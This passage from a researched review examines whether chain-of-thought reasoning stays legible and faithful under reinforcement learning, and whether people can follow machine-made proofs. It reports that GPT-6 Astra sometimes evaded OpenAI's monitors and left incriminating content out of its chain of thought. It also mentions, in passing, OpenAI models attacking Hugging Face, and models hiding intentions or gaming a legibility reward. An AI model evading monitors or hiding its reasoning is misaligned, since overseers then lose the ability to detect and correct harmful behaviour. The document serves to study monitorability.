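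Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, purely for correctness, then trained another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the solver scored 57.0% on new problems and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's scored 22.3%. Using separate models nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy from making solutions checkable, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

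A translator may make the solver's reasoning easier to read by representing it less faithfully. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and theirs did so 99.8% of the time. But a translator could pass this test by turning a lucky guess into a tidy proof, which would misrepresent how the solver reached its answer. This is a problem for someone looking for signs of dishonest or dangerous reasoning in the solver, though not for someone who only wants to check the answer.

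### Jose's study of DeepSeek-R1

Evidence that RL makes larger models' reasoning illegible has held up less well. In 2025, Arun Jose reported that several reasoning models, including R1, sometimes wrote nonsense in their chains of thought. He gave R1 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three answers to each. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1's average score was 4.3, and Jose reported that 29.4% of its answers scored above 7. Some passages were strings of unrelated words and fragments.

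Many companies run the open model R1 for customers, and Jose had used Targon's copy. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that this copy was faulty and repeated the experiment with the same code on Novita's. The table shows the results from *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
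| Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's answers scored above 5. Novita's copy was also more accurate, especially on the questions where Targon's had written the worst nonsense. On those questions, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. A fault in Targon's set-up can explain this difference, but RL can't, because both companies were running the same trained model.

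Jose accepted this and said his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had given too high an illegibility score to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. He still thinks models may get some use out of illegible reasoning. In another test, he collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. He argues that it is a concern if a model can make better use of a text than people can, even if clearer reasoning would have worked better.

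Jose's study is therefore no longer good evidence that R1's reasoning is illegible. The milder problems DeepSeek found in R1-Zero, such as mixed languages, don't depend on that study.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

A language model's rating of a text is a crude measure of legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of each chain and had it finish the problem each time. A chain's score is the weak model's average accuracy across these lengths. The score should be low if the strong model skips steps that a weak model can't fill in. To keep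 the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

The table shows some of the results. In the last two columns, 1 is the best of 12.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for usefulness to weak models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32 billion parameters) | 68% | 6 | 10 |
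| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. Roytburg and colleagues overstate this pattern when they say that the highest-performing models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B fits their description, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, the third and fourth most accurate models, rank first and third. The distilled model learned by copying R1's reasoning but ranks seven places below R1.

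These models differ in size, data and training, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of RL. Weak models also read differently from people. The reasoning that helped them most was often long and repetitive, which might well tire a human reader.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) scored the written reasoning of several leading commercial models for legibility and for "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They found the reasoning highly monitorable even on difficult problems. As in Jose's study, a language model gave the scores, but the researchers first checked the method on text they had deliberately made worse.

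### How much an answer depends on the reasoning

Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time, though at least one of the arguments must be wrong. This tendency also suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers.

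To find out what RL does to faithfulness, researchers need to follow the same model through training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record pₖ, the probability it gives to the answer it reached after the full chain of T tokens. Then

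CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the chain and 90% from then on. Using natural logarithms, each cut in the first half contributes 0.37 and each later cut contributes nothing, so CIR is about 0.18. If the answer is almost settled before the reasoning begins, with a probability that is already 85% at the start and reaches 90% only at the very end, CIR is about 0.003.

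Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get the answer from the chain of thought alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then have GPT-4o mini work it out twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. They call this test lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step. SR concerns what a reader can get from the text, so it is closer to a measure of legibility, whereas CIR measures part of faithfulness.

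The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of problem with a reward only for the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. RL therefore had no consistent effect on either measure, and starting scores were moderately good predictors of final scores. In geometry, the model wrote out slopes and equations, and its reasoning became more important to the answer. When it had to mirror and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

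Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need to reason in words on some of these problems. To check, they trained another copy to answer immediately. On problems where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote out its reasoning was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the copy that didn't. On the other problems, the copy that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate. CIR and SR rose reliably only on problems where RL had improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

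This is fairly reassuring about problems that a model can't solve without writing, since a correct answer depends on the text. But it also means that a chain of thought may reveal very little about anything the model can do without one. Stronger models will likely be able to do more without one.

### Restoring faithfulness without human examples

Yu and colleagues then tried to improve the reasoning on eight kinds of problem where both measures had ended near zero. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on a few examples of good reasoning without the final answers. The table gives approximate values after RL.

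| Reasoning examples before RL | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. With enough examples, CIR and SR kept rising during RL, although the reward still depended only on the final answer.

The smaller model needed examples of explicit reasoning, and these came from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers had told to explain each step as if teaching a student. Because people did not write the examples, the result is not clear evidence that human data keeps machine reasoning understandable, though o3-mini had itself learned from human text.

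The researchers also found a remedy that needed no examples. They added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = accuracy reward + α × SR

or the same with CIR. With a weight of 1, both measures improved, even though the reward included only one of them, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could raise SR cheaply by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also calculated SR after removing any paraphrase of the question. It still improved.

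Kirchner and colleagues had found a large loss in accuracy, while Yu and colleagues found almost none. One likely reason is that SR only requires reasoning to point to an answer, whereas Kirchner's reward required it to convince a verifier trained to expect tricks. The models and problems also differed. The loss from making reasoning readable therefore depends on how strict the requirement is, and DeepSeek's small loss in coding came from a very mild one.

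Kirchner and colleagues warned that any training pressure on the chain of thought, such as rewarding the reasoning itself, may lead a model to hide its intentions. The reasoning would then score well but become less faithful in the cases that matter most.

### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A high CIR means a model uses its chain of thought, but the model may not use the words as a reader would expect. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using school mathematics problems generated by a program, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees and the organs each one has. The program records which quantities each step should use, so a checker can test the reasoning line by line.

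The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On new problems of that length, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, 58% of answers were correct, but 31.6% of those had invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had no mistakes in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily overlook.

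Some of these mistakes are less serious than they sound. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value happens to be right. Correct answers by luck are also fairly common, because every answer is a remainder after division by 23, and a program that always output zero would be right about 15% of the time.

The researchers also deliberately damaged the training examples. When they shuffled the words lightly, at a setting of 10%, the model scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, about the same as before, although none of its reasoning passed the checker. At 30%, its score fell to 27.8%. When they paired each problem with the reasoning for an unrelated one, the model still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the short ones. On longer problems it did little better than always answering zero. A text can therefore help a model reach the right answer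 without being a valid argument for it.

None of these models went through RL, so reasoning can become unreliable without it, even when every training example is valid. Invalid reasoning may still be faithful, because it may accurately record a faulty calculation. Puduppully and colleagues make the same point and do not claim to have measured faithfulness.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower monitorability than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a model's chain of thought allows people or other models to detect what it is doing. The more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely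 to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

The decline seems to be mainly in faithfulness, since text can leave out something important and still be easy to read. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that appears to be about something else.

A model can be less monitorable without behaving worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if any of those flags depended on reading the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could have reduced its count.

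These results don't show that RL caused the decline. OpenAI's overview gives no cause. Astra is more capable than Sol, and OpenAI had changed both the pretraining data and the way it graded answers during RL. To separate these effects, researchers would have to save copies of one model throughout RL and test them all the same way. They could then repeat the training with a different reward and see whether monitorability fell as much.

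### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Astra's architecture is another possible cause. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that OpenAI built part of the model as a looped Transformer. In an ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, that passes through the network's layers once. The last layer produces the next token, which becomes part of the input for the one after it. If the reasoning is too long for one pass, the model has to write some of it down.

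A looped Transformer sends the vector through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A 40-layer network that uses 10 of its layers four times gives each token 70 layers of processing (30 + 4 × 10), and the 30 extra layers add no text to the written reasoning. A vector can also hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector may contain thousands of numbers.

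According to Kahn, studies have found that looped Transformers can perform as well as standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This gives companies a strong financial reason to use them. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by distillation.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the models' chains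 of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

A looped model would do some of its reasoning in vectors even if it had only imitated human text. A self-taught model built on an ordinary Transformer would still have to write down any long line of reasoning, though perhaps not in a form people could read. Researchers would need tools like the probes they used on AlphaZero to follow reasoning that stays in vectors, and those probes can find only the concepts people think to look for.

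## Whether people can follow machine-made proofs, 2024–2026

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so hidden reasoning matters less in mathematics than in most subjects. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, breaks the argument into steps so basic that a small program called the kernel can check each one. The result of this check can serve as a verifiable reward, so an AI system can practise on millions of theorems and might go beyond what people have written.

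Mathematics is also a test of the claim about understanding, because this reward, like R1-Zero's, does not depend on whether a reader learns anything. A ten-line proof that explains why a theorem is true gets the same reward as a ten-thousand-line proof that checks one case after another.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone writes "for some n" where the problem requires "for every n", Lean will accept a proof of the much easier claim.

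### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, generated about a thousand formal proofs for every human-written one it started with. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

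AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind fine-tuned one of its Gemini language models to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove whatever the translation states.

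Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step, much as a chessboard shows the position after each move. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one possible step is to split the goal into two cases, even n and odd n. In the first case n² and n are both even, and in the second both are odd, so their sum is even either way. Once Lean has accepted both cases, nothing remains to be proved.

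AlphaProof's language model suggests steps, and a tree search tries them out. Unlike a game, a proof has no opponent, but when a step splits the proof into cases, the search has to prove every case. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof learns from its own search. It trains the language model on each proof it completes, and the model can then prove harder theorems.

If every attempt at a hard problem fails, a model has no proof to learn from. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof therefore trained on its own variations of the contest problems. A variation of a problem about all whole numbers might cover only the even ones. Training on proofs of the variations improved the model until it could solve the original problem. Zhang, Neubig and Yue later found a similar effect in small models, which learned to solve longer problems by practising on ones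 just within their ability.

AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two on combinatorics. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

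This result is below the best human level, so it can't show that AlphaProof exceeded an example ceiling. AlphaProof also relied on human data for its pretraining text, its first formal proofs and the problems from which its practice set was made.

### Whether AlphaProof proves theorems differently

Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof proves theorems in a manner "quite different" from human mathematicians. Its search is different, since no person trains on millions of formal problems or tries proof steps at a computer's speed. But it also trains on easier versions of a problem, a more familiar method that mathematics teachers recommend.

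There is little evidence about how different the finished proofs are from human ones. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to mark the Olympiad solutions, was very impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction". Mathematicians also admire such constructions in one another's work, so his praise for its originality doesn't show that the proofs are unlike human ones. To test for a difference, researchers could translate contestants' solutions into Lean and ask mathematicians to tell them from AlphaProof's. Without the translation, the comparison would mostly show the difference between Lean and prose.

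### Open problems posed by Paul Erdős

By 2026, AI models were proving new theorems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, but mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. This is good evidence that they understood the argument, because improving a result usually takes more than checking it.

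Most of the earlier successes were less impressive. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems. He chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026 for a new benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI.

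Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. Comparator blocks tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000.

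| Problem | What Astra settled | Bloom's account of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved a conjecture from 1931 about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Uses linear algebra, but he found another formulation more natural |
| 74 | Disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite networks | Elementary, and proceeds step by step |
| 126 | Proved that sums of pairs from a set of numbers involve many different primes | Three different proofs, all elementary and reasonably short |
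| 548 | Proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 | "surprisingly short and elegant" |
| 571 | Proved a conjecture about how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | The most difficult of the five, and proper understanding will take time |

The Erdős–Sós conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. For example, any graph with 10 points and 11 lines contains every four-point tree.

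Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the points in some order, v₁ to vₙ, and choose a later point vⱼ that a line joins to v₁. If the graph has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to choose an order and a vⱼ. An argument by induction shows that, for any tree T with k points, this number is at most

C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) counts the choices in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T rooted at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero and

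2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain T.

Counting in two ways is a standard method in this field. People had proved many special cases of the conjecture over more than 60 years, but the general proof is short enough to outline in a paragraph. A result beyond what people had achieved can therefore be easy to follow. Problem 571 may be an example of a result that is hard to follow, though its proof might become easier once experts have worked out how it relates to earlier research. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that nobody has yet properly "digested" any of the five proofs.

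Astra also had an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. Access to these papers had made no difference to accuracy in tests on another benchmark, but Astra could still consult human mathematics while producing these solutions.

### What mathematicians have checked in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 families, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. The release also included solutions to several problems in Bloom's set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29.

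About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

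A Lean proof and the paper published with it can also differ. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, someone who read only the paper would be studying an argument that Lean had never checked. A clear paper could then mislead readers about what the machine had done, as an unfaithful chain of thought can.

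OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeats the company's statement that an internal model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". The statement leaves out what text the model learned from, which problems it practised on and what earned a reward. OpenAI's language models are normally trained first on human text, so these results are not evidence of what a system can do without human data. If the results are correct, they show that a model that starts from human text can prove theorems people have not yet proved.

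### What readers made of the manuscripts

Readers disagree about how well the model writes. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed an improvement in how the papers he read cited other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

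These complaints are partly about unfinished writing. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, and people had edited only some of them. People edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, to make it more readable, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For ten results that OpenAI had announced in August, people worked with the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, according to the company, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

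Rewriting a proof can also reveal a simpler idea. Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem constructs a sequence of matrices, or tables of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. A mathematician who struggles with the original may therefore be struggling with the presentation rather than the idea.

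### Long proofs without machine learning

Some proofs were too long for people to read long before machines learned to write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. In 2016, a program produced a 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825. Anyone can understand the question and the method of splitting it into cases, but the proof gives no memorable reason why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825. Neither program learned from human proofs or from its own experience.

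People can also write proofs that no one person can fully understand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof that classifies finite simple groups, the building blocks of a kind of algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. The startup Axiom Math translated it into Lean in 2026 and reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. AI agents at Anthropic needed about 13 million lines of code to translate the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

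Formalizing a short proof can make it enormous. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version was longer mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Both versions used the same idea, so line count is a poor measure of how alien a machine's mathematics is.

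A better measure would compare human and machine proofs of the same theorem, both in prose and of similar length. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, already has much of what this comparison would need. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved with short, unpublished proofs. Thirty referees then assessed 39 solutions by AI systems for correctness, exposition and novelty, without knowing their source. If the organisers mixed in the mathematicians' own proofs and asked the referees to explain each argument afterwards, they could find out whether the machine proofs were harder to understand. To learn whether training on human data affected this, they would also need a system that had learned mathematics without such data.
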